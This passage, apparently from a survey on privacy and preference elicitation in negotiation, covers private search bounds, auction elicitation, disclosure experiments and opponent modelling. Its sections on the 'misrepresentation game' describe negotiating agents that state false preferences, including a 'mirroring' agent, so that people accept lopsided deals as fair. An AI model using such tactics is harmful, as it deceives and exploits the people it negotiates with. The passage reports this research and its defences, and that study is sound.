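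Opportunistic bisection meets this condition with far fewer queries. With $L = 4$, the learner starts with four pairs of queries. Each pair has one query at 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and another 1/1024 above it, and tests whether the target lies in the sliver between them. If no sliver holds the target, the learner runs an ordinary bisection in the interval that does. If a sliver does hold it, the learner already has its answer, but it still runs a sham bisection in a random interval, with coin flips in place of answers, so the observer can never rule out any of the four slivers. The slivers take 8 queries and the bisection takes another 8, for a total of 16 instead of 35.

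With logarithms to base 2, Tsitsiklis and colleagues proved that the smallest sufficient number of queries $N$ for a fixed target satisfies

$$\max\left\{\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon},\ \log\tfrac{\delta}{\epsilon} + 2L - 4\right\} \le N \le \log\tfrac{1}{L\epsilon} + 2L$$

The $2L$ arises because the learner needs at least $L$ plausible hiding places, and each one takes two queries close together. For a random target, they showed that replicated bisection needs $L\log\frac{1}{L\epsilon} + L - 1$ queries, but they had no matching lower bound. Xu (2019), in *Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning*, supplied one:

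$$N \ge L\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} - L\log\tfrac{2}{\delta} - 3L\log\log\tfrac{\delta}{\epsilon}$$

Xu's lower bound is negative in the example with four intervals, so it is no use there. But as the learner's accuracy improves with $L$ and $\delta$ fixed, the ratio between the bound and the number of questions used in replicated bisection approaches 1.

Xu, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, tightened both results. For a random target,

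$$\left\lfloor\log\tfrac{1}{L\delta}\right\rfloor + L\left(\log\tfrac{\delta}{\epsilon} - 2\right) - 1 \le N \le \left\lfloor\log\tfrac{1}{L\delta}\right\rfloor + L\left(\left\lceil\log\tfrac{\delta}{\epsilon}\right\rceil + 2\right) - 1$$

and for a fixed target,

$$\max\left\{\left\lceil\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right\rceil + L - 8,\ \left\lceil\log\tfrac{\delta}{\epsilon}\right\rceil + 2L - 4\right\} \le N \le \max\left\{\left\lceil\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right\rceil + L,\ \left\lceil\log\tfrac{\delta}{\epsilon}\right\rceil + 2L\right\}$$

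The table applies these formulas to the example and to a more demanding search. The upper figure in each range is what opportunistic or replicated bisection uses, and the lower one is a proven minimum.

| | Bisection, no privacy | Fixed target | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 4$, $\delta = 1/4$, $\epsilon = 2^{-10}$ | 10 | 12 to 16 | 23 to 35 |
| $L = 16$, $\delta = 1/16$, $\epsilon = 2^{-30}$ | 30 | 54 to 58 | 383 to 431 |

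Privacy adds at most about $2L$ queries to the search when the target is fixed, but when the target is random, it multiplies the number of queries in most of the search by $L$.

Hiding a fixed target takes fewer queries because the observer has to allow for every possibility, however unlikely, so a sliver that takes two queries to create is as good a hiding place as any other. When the target is random, the observer only has to be right often enough. The four slivers in the example hold the target 0.4% of the time, so an observer who always guesses the last query of opportunistic bisection is right more than 99% of the time. To fool that observer, each decoy has to be as likely as the truth, so it needs its own full search.

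Most negotiators would be unwise to rely on the guarantee that takes fewer questions, because a seller who is right about a buyer's reservation price 99 times out of 100 can profit without being certain. Tsitsiklis and colleagues make a similar point about their own method when $\epsilon$ is very small.

When the target is random, the learner needs fewer queries if it only minds the observer getting very close. Suppose the observer has to be within 1/512 of the target to do any harm, so $\delta = 1/256$. Following the two-phase approach of Xu and colleagues, the learner can use plain bisection for 6 queries to reach an interval of length 1/64. It then splits that interval into four with 3 queries and runs two rounds of parallel searches, which take another 8. The total is 17 queries, compared with 35 before. However, the observer now knows the target to within 1/64, which might be precise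 enough for a seller deciding whether to quote a high or a low price.

### Guessing from where the queries fall

Xu's lower bound relies on an attack called proportional sampling. The observer divides the range into intervals of length $\delta$, counts the queries in each, and picks an interval with probability proportional to its count. It doesn't need to know the order of the queries or work out what the learner was doing.

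The attack works because the learner can't avoid asking many questions near the target. Even a learner that already knew the right interval of length $\delta$ would have to distinguish $\delta/\epsilon$ smaller intervals inside it. With yes-or-no answers, that takes about $\log(\delta/\epsilon)$ queries on average, and queries elsewhere don't help. If the learner makes $n$ queries in total, the observer picks the right interval with probability of about

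$$\frac{\log(\delta/\epsilon)}{n}$$

For this to be at most $1/L$, $n$ must be at least about $L\log(\delta/\epsilon)$. The full proof also allows for a learner that sometimes finds the target early by a lucky guess.

In the ordinary bisection for 0.3, nine of the ten queries fall between 0.25 and 0.5, so the attack picks the correct quarter 90% of the time. Against replicated bisection, it succeeds with probability 9/35 for this target and 1/4 on average over all targets. Xu and colleagues later improved the attack by ignoring the first few queries, which are too spread out to be informative.

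Xu suggests that hiding the target from an observer takes many extra actions in any problem where learning takes many actions and only actions near the target are informative. Without those conditions, hiding can require no extra actions. Suppose a firm wants the price that maximises its profit, and each market test reveals the slope of the profit curve at the price tested. If the firm knows that the curve is a parabola, it can calculate the peak from tests at any two prices. It can choose both prices before it starts, so a competitor who sees only those prices learns nothing about where the peak is.

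Xu, Xu and Yang (2021), in *Learner-Private Convex Optimization*, studied this kind of search for the minimum of a curve whose shape the learner doesn't know in advance. Each answer gives the size of the slope at a point as well as its direction. They found that, as before, privacy adds at most about $2L$ queries if the curve is fixed, and multiplies the number of queries by $L$ if it is random. Knowing the size of the slope saves few queries because, when many shapes are possible, a slope measured far from the minimum doesn't reveal where the minimum is.

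Their random case also covers an observer who knows that some targets are more likely than others. Four equal intervals no longer hide the target if, say, most buyers' budgets fall in the second one. The learner has to pick $L$ separate intervals that are equally likely to hold the target, then run a decoy search in each interval that doesn't hold it, towards a point that would be a believable target.

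### Other questions and other observers

The number of extra questions that privacy requires also depends on what the learner is allowed to ask. So far, each query has compared the target with a single number. Suppose the learner can also ask whether the target lies in a set of its choice, such as "between 0.25 and 0.5, or above 0.75", which is the same as asking whether the target's second binary digit is a 1. Ten such questions, one per digit, locate the target to within 1/1024. The questions are the same for every target, so they reveal nothing about it, and the learner needs no more of them than it would with bisection.

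A tension between speed and privacy returns when some answers are wrong, because the learner then does better by basing each question on earlier answers. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *Privacy-Resolution Tradeoff for Adaptive Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation*, allow questions about arbitrary sets and answers with random errors. In their method, the learner first finds which of $L$ intervals contains the target, using questions that don't depend on the answers, and then searches within that interval adaptively. Each adaptive question covers the matching parts of all $L$ intervals at once, so using the other intervals as decoys takes no extra queries. Sun and Zhou report that their method also beats earlier ones when every answer is correct, but at least part of this advantage comes from allowing questions about arbitrary sets, which a shopper who can only look at one suitcase at a time can't ask.

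Most preferences involve more than one number. Xu and colleagues' 2020 paper extends the problem to $d$ numbers, with each query about one of them. The learner then needs only about $L^{1/d}$ parallel searches per number. With $L = 16$ and four numbers, two searches for each are enough, because an observer who has an even chance of guessing each number gets all four right only one time in 16. This saving depends on the observer needing all four. Two searches protect a buyer poorly if the seller can profit from knowing the buyer's deadline alone, because the seller has an even chance of guessing it.

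For bargaining, the most doubtful assumption is that the answers stay hidden, because an opponent whom the agent questions directly knows its own answers. An observer who sees the answers knows everything the learner does, so decoy questions are useless. Tsitsiklis and colleagues describe an exception. Suppose a customer wants the delivery option with the best balance of cost and speed, and asks a company how each would change at different service levels. The company knows its answers but not how much weight the customer gives to cost and speed. The customer combines the answers with these private weights to decide whether to look at higher or lower levels. The company sees only which levels the customer asks about, so the same methods can hide the customer's choice until the customer places an order.

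Xu considered an observer that misses each query with some fixed probability. In a long search, the queries it sees are still distributed in roughly the same way as the full set, so proportional sampling works nearly as well.

None of these bounds cover an observer that can interfere, such as a shop that influences which comparisons a shopper makes by choosing which suitcases to display. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) deals with an eavesdropper that handles the queries on their way. If the queries are quantum states, the eavesdropper has to measure them to learn anything, and the learner can detect this by testing some of the states it gets back. The proof assumes that the eavesdropper treats every query the same way. Ordinary queries lack this protection because anyone who handles them can copy them without leaving a trace.

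There is also some experimental evidence from machine learning. In federated learning, a central learner sends the current model to many users, who send back suggested changes. Any user can watch the model develop and copy it. *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness* (Jain, 2023) simulated this with a model that detects hate speech. The learner switched between useful and misleading queries, depending on how training was going. An eavesdropper with no data of its own built a model that was 52% accurate, compared with 83% when the learner didn't try to hide. With a small public dataset, the eavesdropper's accuracy rose to 69%. Unlike the bounds above, these figures don't rule out a better attack.

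### Auctions that question bidders in turn

In the problems so far, the questions revealed the learner's findings to an outsider. In an auction or an election, the questions can also reveal one participant's answers to another, who may then have a reason to lie.

Auctioneers have good reason to ask questions one at a time when bidders can bid on combinations of items. With 20 items there are more than a million possible bundles, and no bidder wants to value each one. *Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Auctions* (Conen and Sandholm, 2001) proposed a program that asks bidders only for the information needed to find the best allocation. Its questions to one bidder therefore depend on what the others have said.

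The problem appears even with one item. Suppose Cara and Dev both want a painting, which is worth 60 to Cara. The auctioneer asks Dev whether it is worth more than 50 to him. If he says yes, the auctioneer will ask Cara about 75, and if he says no, about 50. Cara knows this procedure, so when the auctioneer asks her about 50, she can tell that Dev said no.

If she truthfully says yes, the auctioneer knows that she should win, stops asking, and charges her 50. If she says no, the auctioneer asks both of them about 25. If Dev says no again, Cara can say yes and get the painting for 25, which raises her gain from 10 to 35. If he says yes, she can keep saying yes until he drops out. She can lose the painting by lying only if Dev's value is very close to 50. If she hadn't known his first answer, lying would have been riskier, because he might have valued the painting at 55 and won.

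Conen and Sandholm's remedy is to ask enough questions to work out Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, under which each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the other bidders get. For a single painting, that is the second-highest value, so the auctioneer has to keep questioning Dev after it knows he has lost. If it finds that his value is 20, it charges Cara 20. Her answers can still affect whether she wins, but if Dev is truthful they can't change the price she pays for winning, so she has no reason to lie.

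Sandholm and Boutilier (2006), in a survey chapter with the same title, explain that this makes truthful answers an *ex post equilibrium*. Each bidder does best by answering truthfully if the others do, whatever their values turn out to be, so nothing a bidder infers from the questions gives it a reason to lie.

This guarantee is weaker than that of a sealed-bid auction with the same payments, where honesty is best whatever the other bidders do. Suppose the auctioneer asks Cara first, then asks Dev about 50 if she says yes and about 25 if she says no. Dev has decided to say yes to everything if his first question is about 50, and no to everything if it is about 25. Cara loses the painting if she honestly says yes, but gets it for almost nothing if she lies at first and says no. Dev couldn't follow this plan with sealed bids, because nothing he saw would depend on Cara's bid.

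An auctioneer could avoid the leak altogether by asking every bidder the same fixed list of questions, like the 1,023 evenly spaced queries. But with a million bundles, a fixed list loses most of the benefit of asking selectively.

The payment rule itself reduces privacy, mostly for losing bidders. In the original auction, Dev could have stopped after one answer, which showed only that his value was at most 50. To find the payment to the nearest whole number, the auctioneer has to ask him roughly six more questions. By the end it knows that he would pay 20, and it can use that information when it next sells a similar painting.

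## Questioning an opponent who expects answers in return

The simplest way to find out what an opponent wants is to ask, but people who answer a question about their priorities usually expect to hear something back. An agent that asks a seller whether the delivery date matters more than the payment terms will soon have to reveal some of its own priorities.

*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) describes reciprocal information exchange, in which people reveal their preferences if, and only if, the other side reveals something comparable. Negotiators need honest information to find trades that benefit both of them, but *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) points out that both sides share the gains from a disclosure while only the discloser risks exploitation. Trading one answer for another is a compromise that informs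 both sides while keeping either from learning much more than the other.

That protection depends on the answers being true. An agent that asks real questions and gives false answers in return can learn its opponent's priorities while hiding its own.

### The misrepresentation game

In the misrepresentation game, a player tries to learn the opponent's preferences without revealing its own. It also looks for a false set of preferences it can state to get as much as possible while the opponent still believes the deal is fair and efficient. A deal is efficient if no other deal would help one side without hurting the other. Gratch and colleagues call a deal fair if the two sides' payoffs are as equal as possible.

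They assume that the opponent is a typical human negotiator who is honest and wants a deal of this kind. They also assume a fixed-pie bias, a common tendency to expect that the other side has the same priorities, so that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

Suppose a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. Every piece of fruit is worth $5 to him. She only wants the apples, which are worth $10 each to her. If both are honest, she takes two apples and he takes everything else, so each gets $20. If she says that she likes all the fruit equally, it seems fair for her to take the apples and him the oranges. She gets $30 and he gets $15, but he thinks they came out even.

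Gratch and colleagues state the general problem for $N$ issues. Each player ranks the issues, which gives $N$ points to the most important one and 1 point to the least. Let $a_i$ be the liar's true points for issue $i$, $b_i$ the opponent's points, and $\hat a_i$ the points in the ranking that the liar feigns. There is an amount $L_i$ of each issue, of which the liar gets $x_i$ and the opponent $y_i$. For any feigned ranking, the two agree on the deal that solves

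$$\max_{x,y} \sum_i \hat a_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \hat a_i x_i \le \sum_i b_i y_i, \quad x_i + y_i \le L_i, \quad x_i, y_i \ge 0$$

The first constraint prevents the liar from appearing to get more than the opponent. The liar chooses the feigned ranking that maximizes its true score, $\sum_i a_i x_i$.

If the liar knows the opponent's ranking and there is the same amount of every issue, its best lie is to claim the opponent's ranking as its own. Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie and cite a proof by Nguyen. When the issues can be split in any proportion, a short argument proves this. Let every $L_i$ be 1, and let $T = N(N+1)/2$ be the total number of points in a ranking.

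1. Whatever the liar claims, splitting every issue in half would give each side an apparent $T/2$. The agreed deal is at least as good as that for both, so the opponent always gets at least $T/2$ by its own true ranking.
2. The liar therefore can't do better than its favourite among all the deals that leave the opponent with $T/2$.
3. If the liar claims the opponent's ranking, the two seem to want exactly the same things, so every deal that divides the points evenly looks fair and efficient. The liar can propose the one it likes best, which is the deal in step 2.

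Step 3 assumes that the opponent lets the liar choose among deals that look equally good.

When the two sides rank five issues in opposite orders, honest rankings give each side its top two issues and half of the middle one, for 10.5 points. If one side tells the fixed-pie lie, it gets its top three issues and 3/8 of the fourth, for 12.75 points, and the opponent gets 7.5. The liar gains 2.25 points and the opponent loses 3. In the earlier two-issue trade, the same lie would raise A's payoff from 8 to 8.75 and cut B's from 8 to 5.

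Gratch and colleagues calculated the effect of lying for all 14,400 pairs of rankings of five issues. When the issues were divisible, lying helped the liar unless the two true rankings were the same. When each issue was a single item that couldn't be split, lying sometimes gained nothing, but it never left the liar worse off.

### Finding the ranking with few questions

A liar that doesn't know the opponent's ranking has to ask about it, and then it owes answers. Gratch and colleagues therefore wanted a method that needs few questions, and they took one from research on voting. Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, choose questions by minimax regret. The regret of an option is how much worse it turns out to be than the best option available. If $s(o,v)$ is the score of option $o$ when the true preferences are $v$, then

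$$\text{Regret}(o,v) = \max_{o'} s(o',v) - s(o,v)$$

After some answers, a set $C$ of possible preferences remains. The minimax-regret option is the one whose largest regret over $C$ is smallest, and that smallest value is

$$MMR = \min_o \max_{v \in C} \text{Regret}(o,v)$$

Lu and Boutilier's method looks for the question that could reduce this number the most, and it stops when the number is zero or acceptably low. It doesn't require the probability of each ranking.

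Gratch and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pear, a banana and an apple. The liar likes the pear best and the apple least. The opponent has said it prefers apples to bananas, which leaves three possible rankings. Suppose the opponent accepts any offer worth at least 3 points to it, half its total of 6. The table gives the liar's true score for two offers.

| Opponent's ranking, best first | Give the apple, keep the rest | Keep the pear, give the rest |
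|---|---|---|
| Apple, banana, pear | 5 | 3 |
| Apple, pear, banana | 5 | 3 |
| Pear, apple, banana | 0 (rejected) | 3 |

Giving up only the apple has the higher average score, but if the last ranking is the true one, the liar gets nothing when it could have had 3. Keeping only the pear has a regret of at most 2, so it is the minimax-regret offer.

One more question can reduce the regret to zero. If the liar asks whether the opponent prefers apples to pears, a yes makes it safe to give up only the apple, and a no means that keeping the pear is best. Asking about bananas and pears is less useful, because one of the answers leaves the last two rankings possible and the regret at 2. After a yes to the apple question, the liar still doesn't know the full ranking, but it doesn't need to, and each question it skips means one fewer answer it has to give in return.

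Lu and Boutilier tested their method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and it found the overall winner after about 12 comparisons per person. A method that tried to learn as much as possible about everyone's preferences needed about 21, the same as asking at random. These were stored rankings, so nobody could answer strategically.

### Three ways of answering back

In Gratch and colleagues' model, the agent asks its opponent for one comparison at a time and volunteers one of its own after each answer. When it has asked enough, it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Gratch and colleagues compared three policies for what the agent says about its own preferences.

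An honest agent makes the true statement that helps the opponent most. An agent following the least helpful policy makes the statement that leaves the opponent with the highest possible regret. If the conversation is about apples and oranges, for example, it might talk about bananas and pears. A mirroring agent repeats the preference it has just heard, so if the opponent says it prefers apples to oranges, the agent says the same, and builds up the fixed-pie lie one statement at a time.

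Lying before the opponent has said much is risky because the agent can't take a lie back without admitting it, whereas an agent that has only been unhelpful can still switch to honesty. Suppose an agent claims to like apples best when it really likes them least, hoping to trade them away for something better. If it then learns that the opponent also likes apples least, it has to either accept apples it doesn't want or admit the lie. Mirroring avoids this problem, since the agent never claims to want something more than the opponent does, but it requires the agent to lie from the first question onwards.

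Gratch and colleagues simulated all three policies in a negotiation over five issues that the two sides ranked in opposite orders, so a negotiator could gain a lot by lying. The simulated opponent always told the truth and accepted only offers that looked fair given what the agent had said. The agent asked between one and ten questions, ten being enough to compare every pair of issues.

Both deceptive policies did better than honesty with few questions, and mirroring did best with all ten, but honesty did better at some points in between. Gratch and colleagues explain that an agent using the least helpful policy makes its first statements before it can tell which lies will be valuable, and those statements limit what it can claim later. A mirroring agent may have a similar problem halfway through, when it has made several false claims but still has to guess which offer the opponent will accept.

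So asking more questions did not always help the agent. But the simulation covered only one pair of rankings, and honesty might work best over a different range for other pairs.

### How people responded to the lie

Gratch and colleagues recruited 75 participants online to test whether real people would accept such offers. Each participant read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit, imagined being one of the negotiators, and decided whether to accept the other's offer. The offer was the same in every version of the dialogue, and only the other negotiator's statements about their own preferences differed.

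| What the other negotiator said | Accepted the offer | Fairness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored, false preferences | 88% | 3.73 |
| True preferences | 58% | 2.81 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 |

The true statements showed that the two sides wanted different things, so participants could see that the other negotiator was keeping most of the gain from the trade. The false statements hid this. Participants trusted the negotiator about equally in all three versions.

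The honest negotiator made the same lopsided offer as the liar, and Gratch and colleagues didn't test an honest negotiator who offered an even split, so this doesn't mean that honesty loses deals. Telling the truth also did no detectable harm compared with silence, since the difference between 58% and 56% was not statistically significant.

The acceptance rates are imprecise because each version had about 25 participants. Participants also read a finished dialogue, so they couldn't ask a question, refuse to answer, lie or make a counter-offer. A counter-offer would be an effective defence, and Gratch and colleagues suggest proposing the same deal with the shares reversed. In the first fruit example, the man could offer to take the apples and give the woman the oranges. She shouldn't mind if she really likes all fruit equally, but if she was lying, she has to accept fruit she doesn't want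 or take back what she said.

In the five-issue example, the reversed deal would cut the liar's score from 12.75 to 2.25. The opponent would get 7.5 either way, so it risks nothing by proposing the reversed deal. A company that tells different lies to different customers faces another danger because the customers may compare what they were told.

Nazari and Gratch (2016), in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, checked the model against a large collection of face-to-face negotiations. They found that it captured how dishonest people won while seeming fair, even in unstructured conversation. The liars also gave signals that a program could use to detect them.

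### Answering freely or only in return

An honest agent still has to decide whether to answer questions freely or insist on getting something for each answer. Two experiments suggest that answering freely is often better when the two sides have different priorities.

In *Information exchange in negotiation*, Thompson (1991) instructed one member of each bargaining pair either to give information about their own interests or to ask about the other member's. The other member got no instructions about communication. Either instruction improved the pair's joint result, so one side could start the exchange alone. Negotiators who gave information did not earn less than their opponents.

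Mell and Gratch (2017), in *Grumpy & Pinocchio*, tested the policy of answering questions only in return for answers. They had 196 people negotiate online with a software agent for up to ten minutes. Each person and the agent had to divide five units each of gold, iron, bananas and spices, which they valued in opposite orders. An even split was worth 25 points to each, while a good trade was worth 35 to each. If they failed to agree, each got 4.

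Some agents refused to answer direct questions and revealed a preference only after the person had revealed a comparable one. The others also revealed preferences in return for comparable ones, but they answered whenever the person asked. None of the agents lied.

People revealed more about their preferences to the agents that held back. But these negotiations ran out of time more often, and both the person and the agent ended up with fewer points on average. Holding back had no significant effect on which of them finished ahead.

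In this experiment, then, the disclosure loss from answering questions was negative. That result may not hold for revealing reservation prices, which mostly helps the other side push for more. The agents also made and accepted only offers they considered roughly fair, and people might have used a greedier opponent's answers differently.

### Revealing a little at a time

An agent can also control how much it reveals at each stage. Peled, Gal and Kraus (2013), in *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People*, extended their earlier revelation games to as many as five rounds. The hidden information was now each player's coloured chips instead of its goal. In every round, both players could show any of their chips and then took turns proposing an exchange. A player could offer only chips it had already shown, so it had to disclose something in order to trade.

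Their agent, MERN, used earlier games to predict which chips a person would reveal and which offers they would make or accept. For every set of chips it could show, it estimated what the person would do next and what its own best offers would then be, and it chose the set with the highest expected final score. That score reflected any harm from disclosure, because the predictions took into account how people respond to what they have seen.

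MERN averaged 102 points in 24 games against people, and its human opponents averaged 86. People playing each other averaged 64. Peled and colleagues credit some of this to gradual revelation, but they do not report results for a version that showed everything at once. MERN also bargained unusually hard in the first four rounds and became generous in the fifth. One of its opening offers would have given it 115 points and the person 25, while a final-round offer would have given it 80 and the person 125. The experiment can't separate the effect of this strategy from the effect of revealing chips slowly.

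The timing of a disclosure can matter as much as its extent. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. She should hide her deadline until the price is settled, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. After that, she can safely mention it and may find that the seller also wants a quick sale.

They cite a procurement-auction experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020), in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer would value most. When that location was also the cheapest for suppliers, recommending it before the auction could drive the price down. The winner could instead recommend it afterwards and keep the savings. Only 42% of bidders recommended it when asked beforehand, compared with 94% of winners afterwards.

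An agent that needs information to improve a deal may therefore get better answers by agreeing on a price first and keeping that agreement as a fallback. This doesn't help an agent that needs the answers to decide what price to accept.

### Bargaining only to collect information

So far, both sides have wanted a deal. Buron, Ductor and Guessoum (2018), in *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining*, consider negotiators who mainly want data. A seller might keep a buyer talking, record every offer and then leave with a better model of the buyer to use next time. Buron and colleagues call agents "curious" if they value such information and "secretive" if they mind giving it away.

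In the simulations, a buyer with reservation price $r$ gets $r\Delta - \text{price}$ if the bargaining succeeds and $r(\Delta - 1)$ if it fails. For an ordinary buyer, $\Delta$ is 1, so the buyer gets zero from a failure. For a curious buyer, $\Delta$ starts at 1 and rises with the number of proposals, so the buyer gains from a long negotiation even if it fails. For a secretive buyer, $\Delta$ falls with the number of proposals, so the buyer loses from the same failure.

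Buron and colleagues propose three rules to discourage curious agents:

1. Both sides tell a trusted third party their reservation prices, and bargaining goes ahead only if a deal is possible.
2. There is a limit on the number of proposals, which the third party passes on simultaneously so that nobody gains by moving last.
3. If the two sides fail to agree, they have to trade anyway. The buyer pays its declared reservation price, the seller receives its own, and the community keeps the difference.

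Suppose a buyer declares 60 and a seller declares 40. If they fail to agree, the buyer pays 60, the seller gets 40 and the community keeps 20. Both would do better at any price between 40 and 60, so neither has a reason to refuse a deal. *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* proves this in general. It also proves that a curious buyer shouldn't overstate its reservation price to get into more negotiations. For example, a buyer who would pay at most 50, even counting the value of the information, could declare 70 to be matched with a seller who wants at least 60. But it would then pay at least 60 if they agreed and 70 if they didn't.

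Buron and colleagues simulated 10,000 random negotiations for each combination of agents and rules. With all three rules, curious agents' average payoff fell by about a sixth. Secretive agents, who lost on average under ordinary bargaining, gained. Ordinary agents' payoff quadrupled, and because they put no value on privacy, this improvement came entirely from better trading.

The limit on proposals did little by itself. It even raised curious agents' payoffs by about 10% when they faced secretive ones, because more negotiations ended in rejection after the curious agent had already seen the offers. The size of all these effects depends on the formula for $\Delta$, which assumes a value for information instead of deriving it from later negotiations.

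A negotiator may also drag out the talks because they expect their position to improve in the meantime. *False Negotiations* studied people who do this with no intention of agreeing. Forced trade would deter them as well, since they could no longer leave without a deal.

A buyer willing to pay 50 can also exploit the rules by declaring 30. The third party will then match it only with sellers who would accept 30 or less, so the buyer knows this about each seller before anyone has made an offer. Even if the bargaining fails, the buyer pays only 30.

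## Inferring preferences from offers and actions alone

A negotiator who asks questions usually has to answer some in return, but can also learn from the opponent's offers without asking anything. If a buyer keeps giving way on the delivery date but never on the price, the price probably matters more to the buyer. To estimate the buyer's preferences from these concessions, the seller has to assume something about how the buyer chooses offers. If that assumption is wrong, the seller can end up with a wrong estimate and sometimes be very confident in it.

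### Updating a belief after each offer

Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, designed a method that works within a single negotiation, where a side typically sees between 5 and 30 moves. A seller could use it on a buyer as follows:

1. List the preferences the buyer might have. The method assumes that an offer's utility to the buyer is a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i e_i(x_i)$. Here $w_i$ is the weight of issue $i$, and $e_i(x_i)$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the buyer likes the proposed value $x_i$. Each hypothesis combines a ranking of the issues with a shape for every $e_i$, which can rise, fall or peak in the middle. With four issues, the ranking gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.
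2. Assume a pattern of concession. The buyer starts with its favourite outcome and gives up 0.05 of utility per round, so the offer in round $t$ should be worth about $u'(t) = 1 - 0.05t$ to the buyer.
3. When an offer $b_t$ arrives, calculate its utility to the buyer under each hypothesis $h$. The closer this is to the expected utility, the more likely the offer is under that hypothesis:

$$P(b_t \mid h) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(u(b_t \mid h) - u'(t))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

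4. Multiply the probability of each hypothesis by this likelihood, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and wait for the next offer.

Suppose there are two issues and the seller considers two hypotheses equally likely. The buyer's weights are either 0.8 on issue one and 0.2 on issue two, or the reverse. In round 2, when the expected utility is 0.9, the buyer claims all of issue one and half of issue two. That is worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 to the buyer under the first hypothesis and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 under the second. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the offer is less likely under the second hypothesis by a factor of

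$$e^{-0.3^2/(2 \times 0.15^2)} = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$$

The probability of the first hypothesis therefore rises from 50% to 1/1.135, or about 88%.

Some offers reveal nothing about the weights. The buyer's opening claim to all of both issues is worth 1 under either hypothesis, and an even split of both issues is worth 0.5, so neither offer helps the seller rank the issues.

A smaller $\sigma$ means that the seller expects the buyer to follow the assumed pattern more closely. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the same offer would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to only 62%. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the odds in its favour would be about 66 million to one.

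Such confidence is dangerous if the buyer concedes differently than the seller expects. Suppose the second hypothesis is true and the buyer has already come down to 0.6. The seller sees the same offer and, with $\sigma = 0.15$, becomes 88% sure of the wrong ranking. If the buyer repeats the offer in the next round, when the seller expects 0.85, the seller becomes 97% sure. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that being too certain about the opponent's tactics can lead to incorrect results.

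In experiments, the method improved deals for both sides. One test used a service contract with four issues and 810,000 possible outcomes. When the dealer learned the buyer's preferences, the dealer got a utility of 0.83 and the buyer got 0.76, compared with 0.64 and 0.56 when the dealer made concessions without considering those preferences.

The buyer gained partly because the dealer, choosing among offers that were equally good for itself, picked the one it thought the buyer would like best. It could instead have used its estimate of the buyer's preferences to find the least generous offer the buyer would accept, as A did in the earlier trade over two issues. Hindriks and Tykhonov reported only the deals and left assessing the accuracy of the learned preferences to future work.

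The list of hypotheses also becomes unmanageable as the number of issues grows. Ten issues with ten possible shapes each would produce about 36 quadrillion hypotheses. For large negotiations, Hindriks and Tykhonov estimate each weight and each shape separately, using the current best guess for everything else.

### Counting offers and interpreting messages

Frequency counting is simpler and requires no assumption about how fast the buyer concedes. The seller counts how often each value appears in the buyer's offers and treats the common ones as preferred. Many versions also give more weight to issues on which the buyer rarely changes its demand. For example, if the buyer claims all of issue one in three consecutive offers while its claim on issue two falls from all to three quarters to half, issue one gets the larger weight. This method still assumes that the buyer concedes first on the issues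 that matter least to it.

*ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a program that used frequency counting to estimate its opponents' preferences in a 2022 competition for negotiating agents. The program uses this estimate mainly near the deadline, against opponents that concede late. It then returns to the best offer it has received if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. It chooses its own offers at random from deals of similar value, partly to make its strategy harder to detect.

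ChargingBoul came second in the competition with an average utility of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. Shymanski gives no figure for the accuracy of the program's preference estimates, and the ranking is poor evidence of that accuracy. The program came first in a later comparison in which the agents competed without their learning mechanisms, so its success may have depended little on what it learned about its opponents.

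An opponent's messages can provide further evidence of its preferences. The method in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* keeps the Bayesian update and adds a second likelihood for what the opponent says. A language model first reduces each message to a simple claim, such as "issue one is important". The method then assumes that the probability of a negotiator calling an issue important equals the issue's weight.

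In the worked example, the buyer would call issue one important with probability 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second. If the buyer said this after making the offer, the seller's confidence in the first hypothesis would rise from 88% to 97%. If the buyer called issue two important instead, that confidence would fall to 65%. Because the method treats messages as broadly truthful, a buyer could mislead the seller this way without penalty.

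The experiments used GPT-4.1, an older language model, to play six parties negotiating over a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. The table shows the mean squared error of the lead negotiator's estimates, and how often all six agreed in 500 negotiations when every party estimated the others' preferences.

| Basis of the estimates | Error, all opponents | Error, mayor | Error, environmental party | All six agreed |
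|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers only | 189 | 112 | 324 | 56% |
| Offers and messages | 159 | 159 | 201 | 62% |
| Language model's direct guess | 163 | 167 | 129 | 32% |

Messages reduced the average error by about a sixth, but they made the estimates of the mayor's preferences worse. Deals that satisfied at least five parties, including the two with a veto, were also slightly more common with offers alone (92%) than with offers and messages (89%).

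Average accuracy was a poor guide to success in these negotiations. The language model's direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the combined method's, but they led to full agreement half as often. Parties that made no explicit estimates did better, reaching full agreement 37% of the time.

### Working backwards from an equilibrium

When people play the same game many times, an observer can look for preferences that would explain their behaviour. In the earlier game, an agent requests one of two items while an opponent blocks one. Suppose the first item is now worth 3 to the agent and the second 1, and the opponent loses something whenever the agent gets an item.

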